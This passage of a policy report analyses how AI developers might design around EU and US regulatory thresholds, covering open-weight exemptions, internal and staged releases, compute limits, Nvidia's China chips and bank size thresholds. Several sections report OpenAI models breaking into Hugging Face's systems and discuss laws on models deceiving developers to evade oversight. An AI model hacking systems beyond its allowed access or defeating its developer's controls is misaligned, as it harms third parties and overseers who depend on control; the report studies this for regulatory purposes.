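The text clearly lets a developer publish weights and keep the data secret, as long as it publishes the summary. It also requires very little documentation. The usage information must be clear enough for others to run, change and share the model, but the Commission sets no minimum length and asks for no test scores.

A developer can also give away a basic model and sell a better one. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta released the model's weights shortly after launching Muse Wonder, a more advanced model that it plans to keep proprietary. If two such models come from separate pre-training runs, the free one can qualify for lighter duties on its own, while the paid one remains subject to the ordinary duties.

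Muse Spark Open may be too large for the exemption, whatever its licence. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it has 42 billion active parameters, so pre-training on about 40 trillion tokens would be enough to pass 10^25 FLOP.

It is less clear whether the free version keeps its exemption when it shares a pre-training run with the paid version, because the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one such run as a single model. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, adds 5 × 10^23 FLOP of fine-tuning, and publishes the result, for a total of 8.5 × 10^24. It then spends another 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning and sells the improved version, which brings the total to 1.15 × 10^25. If the two versions are one model, the paid version's extra training has turned the free version into a systemic-risk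 model and ended its exemption.

If the total had stayed below 10^25, the same rule would leave a single model with one version whose weights are public and another whose weights are secret. The guidelines allow premium versions but don't specify whether the secret one shares the exemption. It probably shouldn't, since the Act's preamble justifies the exemption by the transparency that published weights provide.

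### What audits of openness have found

*Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) rates 40 text generators and six image generators as open, partial or closed on each of 14 features. Many systems billed as open source turned out to be "open weight" at best. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also concluded that many providers withhold information about training data to evade scientific, legal and regulatory scrutiny. Their audit is good evidence that providers withhold this information, but weaker evidence of their motives. As they acknowledge, publishing data can also carry commercial risks and expose a company to lawsuits.

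Dingemanse and Liesenfeld, two researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, run the European Open Source AI Index. The index groups its criteria under availability, documentation and access (Dingemanse and Liesenfeld, 2025). Reviewers check, for example, whether a developer documents its data sources, publishes its training code and has a peer-reviewed paper. They also check whether the whole project, including the data, is covered by licences approved by the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that sets standards for open-source software.

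On 27 August 2026 the European Open Source AI Index listed about 120 systems, apparently from most to least open. YuLan-Mini, from China's Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence, was first and Apertus second. Llama 4 was more than two-thirds of the way down, and Alibaba's Qwen and xAI's Grok 2 were near the bottom. Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton, was last. Proton calls Lumo open source, but the index found nothing open about it.

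These rankings don't show which models qualify for the exemption. A model with a permissive licence can qualify even if its data is secret and it ranks low, but a research-only licence disqualifies even a thoroughly documented model. The rankings also don't show that anyone has misused the exemption. The guidelines describe no application process, so a provider that believes it qualifies can decide not to write the documents, and outsiders have no list of the providers that have done this.

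*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) examined more than four million Hugging Face pages describing models, datasets and applications, and found that only 1,394, or 0.033%, mentioned the AI Act in a relevant way. Nine of those pages included an argument that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One owner relied on the 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models, mistaking it for part of the Act itself.

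Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that some publishers stay silent because they are relying on the open-source exemption, often wrongly. A third of the models had no descriptive page, and an earlier study they cite found that only 37.8% of models on the site declared a licence in machine-readable form. A model without a licence can't qualify for the exemption, because users have no clear right to modify or share it. But many of the site's three million models are probably too small, or too lightly modified, to give their publishers any duties as providers of general-purpose models, so the missing licences are poor evidence of how many providers are breaking the law.

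### Competing definitions

The Open Source Initiative published its own definition of open-source AI in October 2024. According to *MusGO*, the definition requires developers to provide the source code, the weights and sufficient information about the training data. Some advocates of open data call even this open-washing, because developers can withhold the data itself.

The Model Openness Framework sorts releases into three classes. The lowest requires weights and thorough documentation, the middle one adds code, and the highest adds the training data. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, notes that the framework recommends permissive licences for a model's code, data and documentation.

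| Component | EU exemption | Open Source Initiative | Framework's lowest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Required | Required | Required |
| Architecture | Information required | Covered by the code | Required |
| Training code | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Training data | Summary, required of all providers | Detailed information | Description of the data |
| Documentation | Usage information | Not required beyond the data | Technical report and model description |
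| Evaluation results | Not required | Not required | Required |

The EU therefore demands less disclosure than either alternative. It is stricter about charging money, since traditional open-source licences allow people to sell copies. But it is more lenient about safety restrictions, because the Open Source Initiative requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose.

Neither alternative has become a standard that the EU could simply adopt. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) describes the meaning of open source in AI as unresolved and reports that the Initiative's definition "did not gain support". OpenUK, which represents the open-technology industry, prefers to assess each component separately and observes that people increasingly say "open weight" models instead.

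### Does a thin definition reward open-washing?

Open Future, a European think tank, criticised the exemption as soon as negotiators agreed on it. In its *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023), Paul Keller argued that any well-run open-source project should produce documentation anyway. The exemption lets open models be less well documented than proprietary ones, which he said gives companies a reason to use open licences "while violating their spirit". Keller would have kept the Act's separate exemption for open-source AI systems (finished applications) and dropped the one for general-purpose models.

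Others put more weight on what people can do with a model once they have it. The European Commission's *Europe's Open-Source AI Landscape*, a summary of a report on the sector, says open models let universities, public bodies and businesses use AI without depending on proprietary systems. It also reports that more than half of developers regularly use open models, datasets or tools. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models themselves, finds that users judge openness mainly by how useful the published weights are, and concludes that partly open releases can still support innovation. The forum's users already run open models, so they are likely to agree with that conclusion, but their projects are real evidence of a benefit.

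Published weights also let outside researchers test a model without the developer's permission, examine its internal workings, and repeat the tests later on exactly the same version. But researchers can't tell from the weights alone whether the developer used pirated books or whether test questions leaked into the training data. The exemption is easiest to defend for the duty to inform other businesses, because those businesses can download and try the model. It is harder to defend for the technical documentation, much of which covers facts that can't be learned from the weights.

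Defenders of the exemption also argue that requiring developers to publish their training data would end most open releases. Many developers would refuse, for the commercial and legal reasons that Liesenfeld and Dingemanse describe, but they would lose only the exemption. They could still publish the weights if they wrote the documentation that closed competitors already have to write, and appointed a representative if they needed one.

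Those duties could still deter a small developer, or one maintaining an old model that earns nothing. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues quote the owner of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image generators, which withdrew them partly "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act. The owner also wanted to simplify its range of models, so this is weak evidence that regulation alone causes developers to withdraw open models.

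The exemption seems too small to explain much open-washing. Meta has promoted Llama as open source since 2023, although its licences fail the Commission's test. Llama 3.1 405B used too much training compute, about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, to qualify under any licence. The label helps attract developers and favourable press whether or not it brings legal relief.

### Open models under American rules

The three state frontier laws give open models no relief, but the federal government plans to treat them more lightly. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that a voluntary government review of advanced models would leave out open ones. The exemption covers open-weight models made by American companies, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026).

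CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September. It is therefore unclear how the framework defines an open model, or whether the exemption ends at some level of ability, as the EU's does. If the exemption has no upper limit, an American company could avoid a safety review of its most capable model by publishing the weights, which it couldn't recall if someone later found a danger. For now, the company could also decline the review, because participation is voluntary.

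## Can limited, staged or internal release postpone duties?

A developer can postpone some duties, but not all, by holding a model back. In the EU, the duty to notify the European Commission can arise before training begins, and under the American state laws a company becomes a frontier developer once the training run starts. Most other duties begin when the first outside customer gets access. The law is least settled for models that a company uses only internally, which are often its most capable.

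### What triggers each duty

The European Commission expects a provider to estimate a model's training compute before the large pre-training run, since by then it has planned the run and reserved the chips. If the total will exceed 10^25 FLOP, the two-week period for notifying the Commission can start before training does. A provider that tries to rebut the presumption of systemic risk keeps its duties while the Commission considers the argument. Failing to notify doesn't postpone the duties either, because they apply from the moment the model met the legal test, and the Commission can designate the model itself and fine the provider.

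The AI Act's other duties for general-purpose models apply once a provider places the model on the EU market, according to the Act's preamble. Under the preamble, providers of systemic-risk models should also assess and reduce risks throughout the model's lifecycle. The Commission considers that lifecycle to begin at the start of the large pre-training run. A developer that plans to sell in the EU can satisfy both provisions by starting its risk assessments during training. One that hasn't decided whether to sell there could argue that it has nothing to notify yet, but the Commission might doubt that a company would spend tens of millions of euros on a training run without a plan for the model.

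Under California's *SB 53* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts, rather than plans, a training run of more than 10^26 operations. But the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with that much compute, so a company could argue that an incident halfway through the run did not involve a frontier model. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2028, because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue.

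| Event | EU (systemic-risk model) | California and New York (frontier model) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the run | Estimate compute; notify the Commission if the total will exceed 10^25 FLOP | No duty |
| Starting the run | Lifecycle begins; risk assessment and security should cover development | Company becomes a frontier developer |
| Finishing the run | No separate duty | No separate duty |
| Using the model internally | Depends on the use | Large developers manage the risks and send summaries to the state |
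| Giving the first outside customer access | Documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary | Transparency report |
| Changing the model later | Update the documents and reassess the risks | New transparency report if the change is substantial |

### Use inside the company only

The European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The Act's preamble excludes purely internal processes that meet neither condition. The Act therefore probably covers a model that sorts job applications in a Dublin office, but not one that only summarises staff meetings.

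A model that helps researchers build the next model is harder to classify. The company could run its current service without it, so it may not be essential. But if the model also writes much of the code behind that service, it would be hard to argue that it isn't. The Commission hasn't explained how much a service must depend on a model for the model to count as essential, so the status of a teacher model that a developer never sells is also unclear.

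*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) makes a broader argument that the Act covers internal models. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The paper notes that companies rarely use a bare model and instead build it into an AI system, such as a coding agent with access to the company's files and chips. The Act applies to systems that a provider puts into service, which includes supplying a system for its own use in the EU. Under the preamble, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. On this reading, the Act covers the model from the day staff in the EU can use the agent.

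Pistillo's argument that the Act covers internal use is weakest on the preamble's exclusion of purely internal processes, which applies "in any case" and so seems to prevail even when the model is part of a system. Pistillo also notes, about another passage, that a preamble cannot override the Act's articles, and the articles cover general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market. Pistillo is more persuasive in arguing that a narrow reading would apply the Act to internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not to those built on the most capable ones.

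A company might instead rely on the exception for models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo interprets it narrowly, by analogy with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small-scale research under controlled conditions from research on products. On this reading, training a small model to misbehave in order to study the failure would count as scientific research, but using a general-purpose model to speed up work on the next commercial one would not. EU data protection law supports a wider reading, because it counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. Even so, the exception is hard to apply to a model that the company also uses for other work.

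A company could try to avoid the question by giving model access only to staff outside the EU. That might not be enough, because the Act also covers AI systems abroad whose output people use in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of a company that shares an internal system's research results with its European staff.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. An "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role, according to OpenAI's technical report. Andrš (2026), in the Lawfare article *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, uses the case to argue that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act just because they never released it. Andrš considers this especially important if AI systems start building their own successors, since much of that work would happen inside companies. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act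 Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident but might not require a company to report a future one. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

The American laws address internal use directly. In California, a large developer's framework must cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, though the law doesn't define "extensively." California requires quarterly summaries of the company's risk assessments but lets the company choose another reasonable schedule, while the New York State Senate required the regulator to agree to any change.

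In California or New York, a large developer that keeps a model internal therefore avoids the public transparency report but remains subject to state oversight. The summaries it gives the state are exempt from public records laws, so outsiders may learn nothing about the model. Incident reports would not make up for this, because a break-in that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage is reportable only if the model deceived its developer to defeat its controls. The deception must also have materially increased catastrophic risk and occurred outside a test designed to provoke it.

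### Previews for selected customers

Calling a release a preview or a beta makes little legal difference. In the EU, even a free preview can count as placing a model on the market. The European Commission's examples of doing so include offering access through an API and copying the model onto a customer's own servers. The Commission sets no minimum number of customers, so giving early access to a single company in the EU would be enough.

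Giving a single customer access also counts as deployment in California and New York, because both states define deployment as access for "a third party". Both exclude access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so a developer can let outside specialists test it for dangerous abilities for months before it owes a transparency report.

The case is less clear when a customer uses an early version for its own work and also sends back comments. The answer depends on whether the primary purpose is that work or evaluation. If a hundred companies pay for access and build products with the model, the developer could hardly claim that they are mainly evaluating it.

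The engrossed Illinois bill (the text as it left its first chamber) also excludes access for "researching" the frontier model. The exclusion would cover a university team that studies how the model works, but not a laboratory that uses the model to study proteins.

The EU AI Act has no express exception for outside testers, but its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. That exclusion probably covers an evaluator who only tests the model.

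### The safety case for releasing in stages

Tests before release cannot reproduce everything that thousands of users will try. With a small group of known customers, a developer can watch for misuse, correct what it finds and withdraw access if something goes wrong, none of which it can do after publishing the weights. Early access can also favour defenders. If a model is good at finding software flaws, security teams that get it a few weeks early can repair their systems before attackers have the same tool.

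Anthropic's release of 9 November 2026 followed this pattern. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable is generally available, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Restricting Mythos did not postpone any transparency duty, because the same model went on general release as Fable that day.

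Later that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

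A company that kept its models internal would owe no public transparency report on them in the American states, and perhaps nothing under the AI Act. But the companies that have done this, and their staff, give safety and security as their reasons, so these cases do not show regulatory arbitrage. The practice is also older than the duties. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release in March 2023, more than two years before the EU's duties for such models began.

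Safety is a better argument for limited release than for indefinite internal use. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and the Hugging Face break-in involved a model that OpenAI had never released. A slow release also doesn't have to exclude regulators, because the Commission can evaluate models before release, as Stan reported.

### Release outside the EU first

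A developer that launches a model only in the United States has not placed it on the EU market, so most of the AI Act's duties don't apply until the model launches in Europe. But if the developer already plans a European launch and the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP, the Commission could expect the developer to notify it before training starts.

The model may also reach Europe through a customer. Suppose a developer in California sells access to a 3 × 10^25 FLOP model to an American travel company, which builds the model into an app and offers the app in Spain. The European Commission then considers the model to be on the EU market, and the developer is its provider despite never having sold anything there.

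The developer can prevent this by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must cover systems that other companies intend to offer there. If the travel company launches in Spain anyway, it becomes the model's provider and must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its systemic risks. It has these duties even though it didn't train the model and may have no access to the weights.

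This rule assigns the duties to a company that is poorly placed to perform them. The alternative would be to hold a developer responsible for sales it had forbidden. In practice, the rule probably deters such sales, because few app companies would knowingly take on systemic-risk duties, and many would also be breaking their contract with the developer.

The Commission offers no sample wording for an exclusion. Meta's policy for Llama 4's multimodal models denies rights only to companies and people based in the EU. An exclusion like this might not be enough, since an American company could still sell Europeans an app built on the model.

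Launching abroad is less useful for postponing the American duties. California's definition of deployment doesn't mention where the third party receiving the model is, so a first release in Asia could still require a transparency report. A late European launch is weak evidence that a developer is avoiding the AI Act's compute threshold, because data protection rules, translation or a shortage of chips could cause the same delay.

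### Updates to a named model

Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission applies this extra time throughout a model's lifecycle. Because one large pre-training run counts as one model, a version released in December 2026 can get the extra time if the first version from the same run was on the market in July 2025. Providers of these older models are also permanently excused from retraining them to correct past actions where this is impossible, but they must disclose and justify the gaps.

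The cut-off date gave developers an incentive to release models early, even on a small scale. Supplying one customer is enough to place a model on the market, so a developer that ran a small preview in July 2025 got the same two extra years to comply as one that held a full launch. Older power plants were exempted from later pollution rules in much the same way.

A developer might therefore want to present a new model as an update to an old one, but the Commission looks at the pre-training run, not the name. A model trained from scratch is new even if its developer calls it version 4.1, and releasing old weights under a new name does not make them a new model. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a model was trained from scratch, but the Commission can demand the information from the provider.

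Treating successive versions as one model also means adding their compute together, so a few small updates can take an older model past 10^25 FLOP. Its developer can't count the updates as part of the old model to get the later deadline and as new models to stay under the threshold. The guidelines do not specifically address whether the developer of a model that crosses the threshold during the transition must notify the Commission at once or can wait until August 2027.

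The extra time is also becoming less valuable, because only eight months of it remain as of December 2026. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer could now match a model from August 2025 with about an eleventh of the compute. Some of that gain comes from later training stages that developers can also apply to old models, but a leading developer would still give up a lot by staying with an old pre-training run for so short a delay.

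Once the duties apply to a model, old or new, they continue after release. Providers must keep their documentation up to date, and for systemic-risk models the Commission suggests thorough reassessments at regular intervals and before key decisions.

How a developer classifies an update matters more in California and New York, where an existing frontier model needs a new transparency report only if it is "substantially modified". Neither law defines the phrase. A large developer's framework must describe how the company decides when a modification is substantial enough to require disclosure, so the company largely sets its own test.

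A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue must publish that test and follow it, or risk a penalty. If it set an implausibly high bar, the public could see it. Frontier developers with $500 million or less in revenue don't need a framework, so they can decide case by case without publishing a test.

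## Is there evidence that the AI industry already designs around thresholds?

No public evidence shows that an AI developer has designed a model to stay below a compute threshold. In the closest documented case, Nvidia designed chips that fell just below the technical limits the United States had set on exports to China. Some of the strongest AI models fall below the American threshold of 10^26 operations, but developers' ordinary efforts to improve efficiency explain this at least as well as avoidance does.

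Evidence of avoidance could include a cluster of models trained with just under 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, especially if there is a gap just above the threshold. A costly design change that only served to put a model under lighter regulation would be more convincing, because it would have no innocent explanation. Developers' planning documents could also state the motive, and a regulator that had demanded those documents could publish its findings.

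### Claude models below 10^26

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many used "considerably less". The total includes reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training, according to a Twitter clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that backslashN reported on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

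These models therefore seem to fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. A model close to the compute threshold might still meet the definition on a broad reading, because the law is unclear about whether compute used to generate synthetic data counts toward it.

According to *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the California Department of Technology's page about the annual review of the law's definitions, the definition of a frontier model should cover "foundation models at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". A definition that leaves out models that advanced the frontier doesn't meet that standard. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, but it stopped taking public comments on 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure.

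The disclosure doesn't show that Anthropic was trying to avoid the threshold. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities, and using less compute saves money whether or not there is a law. A developer trying to avoid the threshold would also give up the least by stopping just below it, so models that used considerably less compute are more likely to have done so for other reasons. Anthropic itself also published the information. Still, the threshold could have influenced a particular training run, and only the company's planning papers could show whether it did.

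Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer under California's law. Kaplan wrote "most", which suggests that at least one model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law covers anyone who "has trained" such a model, so a company doesn't obviously lose that status by training smaller models later. But many of the law's duties apply only to frontier models.

| Duty in California | Does it reach a frontier developer's model below 10^26? |
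|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework (large developers) | No, the framework has to cover only frontier models |
| Publish a transparency report at release | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | No |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use (large developers) | No |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | Partly, because the ban includes statements about how the company manages that risk |
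| Do not retaliate against safety staff who report a breach of the law | Yes, because the duty applies to the company |

Anthropic has long published safety reports, called system cards, with its major releases, so the public may lose little for now. But California's law wouldn't require the company to keep publishing them for a model below the threshold. The EU would still presume that a Claude model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP carries systemic risk.

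The 10^26 figure also dates from 2023. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, a run of that size in late 2026 achieves as much as a run about 200 times larger would have three years earlier. Their range is very wide, but even a much slower rate could explain why strong models fall below the threshold.

### Why nobody has found a cluster

Researchers do not seem to have published a bunching test for AI models at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's database is the obvious source of data for one, but a reliable answer would be hard to get because few models are near the thresholds and most leading developers keep their training compute secret.

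Outside estimates of training compute can be far from the truth. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude had typically been too high. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure, he concluded that some of them were probably below 10^26, and changed his assumptions about the number format, the chips' utilisation and the amount of training data. He thought that Anthropic's larger models, Mythos and Fable, might well be above the threshold.

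Days before the disclosure, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, had put leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks was arguing that a proposed federal threshold was too low, so a high figure helped his case. The figure could also be right for the very largest models, but a researcher who applied it to every leading model would wrongly place many of them above 10^26.

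Errors of this size would hide a real cluster. Suppose that ten models used between 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the threshold of 10^25, and that nine in ten estimates are within a factor of three of the true figure. If estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, only about one of the ten would appear in that range, and about four would appear above the threshold. A researcher could see no bunching even if all ten developers had deliberately kept their models below the threshold.

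The EU's AI Office could get better data because it can ask providers for their training compute totals. But it would still have few models to compare, and the totals need only be accurate to within 30%. It would probably learn more by asking the provider of each model just below 10^25 FLOP how they planned the training run.

### Stated reasons and internal documents

No publicly known internal document shows that an AI developer chose the size of a training run because of a legal threshold. This is weak evidence that it never happens. Staying below a threshold is lawful, so companies have no duty to record or disclose their reasons for doing so, and relevant documents would normally become public only through a leak or a lawsuit.

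Developers have given legal reasons for other choices. Meta cited uncertainty about EU rules when it denied European companies the right to use Llama 4's multimodal models. The AI Act may therefore have changed the release terms, but Meta excluded European companies instead of making a model that qualified for lighter duties. In Mojica-Hanke and colleagues' study, the Hugging Face model owner who cited the 10^23 threshold was relying on it, but may not have trained the model with it in mind.

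### Nvidia's chips for China

The evidence about Nvidia is much stronger, because the company openly built products to satisfy the export limits. On 26 August 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips, or any future chip with roughly the A100's performance, to China. The Commerce Department published a general rule on 7 October.

That rule combined two measurements. One was a performance score, the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. The other was the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

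312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 also exchanges data at 600 gigabytes a second, so it met both conditions for export control. In November 2022, Nvidia confirmed that it was making the A800 for Chinese customers. This chip calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia said the A800 "meets the U.S. Government's clear test for reduced export control".

The H800, a version of the newer H100, followed in March 2023 with the same 400-gigabyte limit. Its performance score was about 15,800, more than three times the figure in the rule, but a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions. Slower links make it harder to train a large model across thousands of chips, but DeepSeek still trained V3 on H800s.

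On 17 October 2023, the Commerce Department dropped the condition on data exchange, so any data-centre chip that scored at least 4,800 came under control. It also added performance density (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) to catch smaller chips that a buyer could combine. Chips that scored at least 2,400 came under control if their density was at least 1.6, as did chips that scored at least 1,600 if their density was at least 3.2.

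Nvidia then prepared three more chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2. Each fell just below one of the new limits.

| Chip | Limit | Chip's figure | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | 600 gigabytes a second (2022) | 400 | 33% |
| H20 | Score of 2,400 (2023) | 2,368 | 1.3% |
| L20 | Density of 3.2 (2023) | 3.14 | 2% |
| L2 | Score of 1,600 (2023) | 1,544 | 3.5% |

Three chips this close to three different limits are hard to explain by chance, and slowing a chip down has no engineering benefit. The H20 was also better than its score suggested. It exchanged data as fast as the H100 and read its memory faster, which matters a great deal when running a finished model. The revised rule had restricted calculation speed but not data exchange or memory speed.

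In December 2023, the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit, she would control the new chip the next day. But the H20 needed no licence until April 2025, when the government began requiring one for it and any chip that matched its memory or data-exchange speed. Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion as a result. The government began granting licences for the H20 that August.

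### How far a chip resembles a model

Like a compute threshold, the export rule used a published number as a proxy for something harder to measure, and crossing it had heavy consequences. Nvidia lawfully lowered its chips' number while keeping much of what customers wanted, and the government had to revise its test. A model developer could similarly stay below a compute threshold by, for example, moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning or distilling a larger model.

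Nvidia had far more at stake than AI developers do, though. It said in 2023 that China and the other affected countries had been providing about 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue, and without new chips it risked losing most of those sales. A developer that crosses the EU's threshold takes on duties that might cost it around €1 million, but it can still sell the model.

Nvidia could also change its product more easily than an AI developer could. It could limit the links on an existing design and keep selling the faster chip elsewhere. A developer that wanted a smaller model for one market would need a separate training run, or at least a separate distillation, and would then have to maintain two models.

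On the other hand, a developer would be harder to catch designing around a threshold. Anyone who buys a chip can measure its speed, so Nvidia's changes were visible at once. Nobody can determine a model's training compute from its answers, and even published weights reveal only the number of parameters. The chips are evidence that a capable company will design to a numerical limit when a large market depends on it, but they are a poor guide to what developers do when crossing a threshold brings only moderate burdens.

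### What regulators have found

The AI Office has mostly supervised providers through technical talks and expects to use its formal powers when talks are not enough, according to the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a summary of the office's published answers. By early December 2026, there was no confirmed public record of the Commission designating a model below the threshold, fining a provider or finding that one had miscounted its compute. No official count of notifications was available either.

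This is weak evidence of how providers behave. The Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, and a provider could correct a doubtful compute total in private talks. The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November concerned safety incidents, and there is no sign that they covered compute.

The known disputes in California also concern matters other than avoiding thresholds. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required. OpenAI denied the accusation. The dispute was about whether a company covered by the law had kept its promises, so it is not evidence that companies avoid the threshold.

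The most serious gap appeared when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That threshold isn't based on training compute. California later sued OpenAI, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in November.

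According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had once opposed SB 53 but in August asked the state to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation. Under the proposal, developers would have to watch for conduct that could defeat another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This category is narrow, and a company facing criticism over a break-in has reasons to support new rules. Even so, the request would have given OpenAI more duties before release.

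State officials want to go further. In November, they recommended mandatory safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and powers to order dangerous models shut down and to cap the use of AI to build more powerful versions of itself, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the standards covered every company, developers would gain less by staying below a compute threshold. But if legislators applied the strictest powers only above a threshold, developers would have much more to lose by crossing it, which would put them in a position closer to Nvidia's.

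## What did financial firms do when rules depended on size or category?

Banks have slowed their growth, moved loans into separate companies and cut their borrowing on reporting dates so that lighter rules would apply to them. Economists know far more about these responses than about those of AI developers, because thousands of banks and listed companies regularly report their finances in dollars. The responses were mostly modest near size thresholds, but much larger where a bank could change how the rules classified its loans and otherwise operate almost as before.

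### Banks just below $10 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, put extra rules on banks with more than $10 billion in assets. These banks came under a new consumer regulator, had to test each year how they would cope in a recession, and could charge shops only about half as much for debit card payments. *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), by two New York Fed researchers in Liberty Street Economics, cites an estimate that the cap on card fees alone cost these banks about $10 billion a year in total.

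Among banks with $9 billion to $11 billion in assets, the share of quarterly observations below the $10 billion threshold rose from 48% in the five years or so before the Act to 77% in the five years or so after it. Banks just below the threshold spent the next year above it in 15% of cases before the Act and 7% afterwards. Bank sizes did not shift in the same way between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion, so a general change in the industry is an unlikely explanation. But the 7% is only 16 cases out of 217, and some banks may have been waiting to cross the threshold with a large merger.

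Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the Act's thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly and charged higher interest on commercial loans. Judging by share prices, investors expected the Act to cost banks above the thresholds more. Banks therefore changed their lending, not just their bookkeeping, to stay below the thresholds, and some of their borrowers probably paid more as a result.

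Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, used the amount of bunching to estimate what the rules cost. For a bank that is indifferent between shrinking to the threshold and accepting the rules, their model puts the cost of the rules, as a share of annual profit, at

τ = 1 − (1 + ln r) / r

Here r is the size the bank would have chosen without the rules, divided by the threshold. Using reports from 2010 to 2018, Alvero and colleagues estimated that the rules starting at $10 billion in assets cost a bank 0.41% of its profit. That corresponds to an r of about 1.1, so only banks that would otherwise have had between $10 billion and $11 billion in assets had a reason to stay below the threshold. A second threshold at $50 billion added 0.11% of profit, and the total cost for a bank of that size was about $4.2 million a year.

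Banks reported much higher costs in surveys cited by Alvero and colleagues, at 9.9% of profit in one and 1.8% in another. The researchers suspect that banks exaggerate when they want lighter rules, and AI companies' estimates of compliance costs deserve the same caution. But a method based on bunching can underestimate the cost. If some banks overlook a threshold or cannot control their size closely, fewer will bunch even when the rules are expensive.

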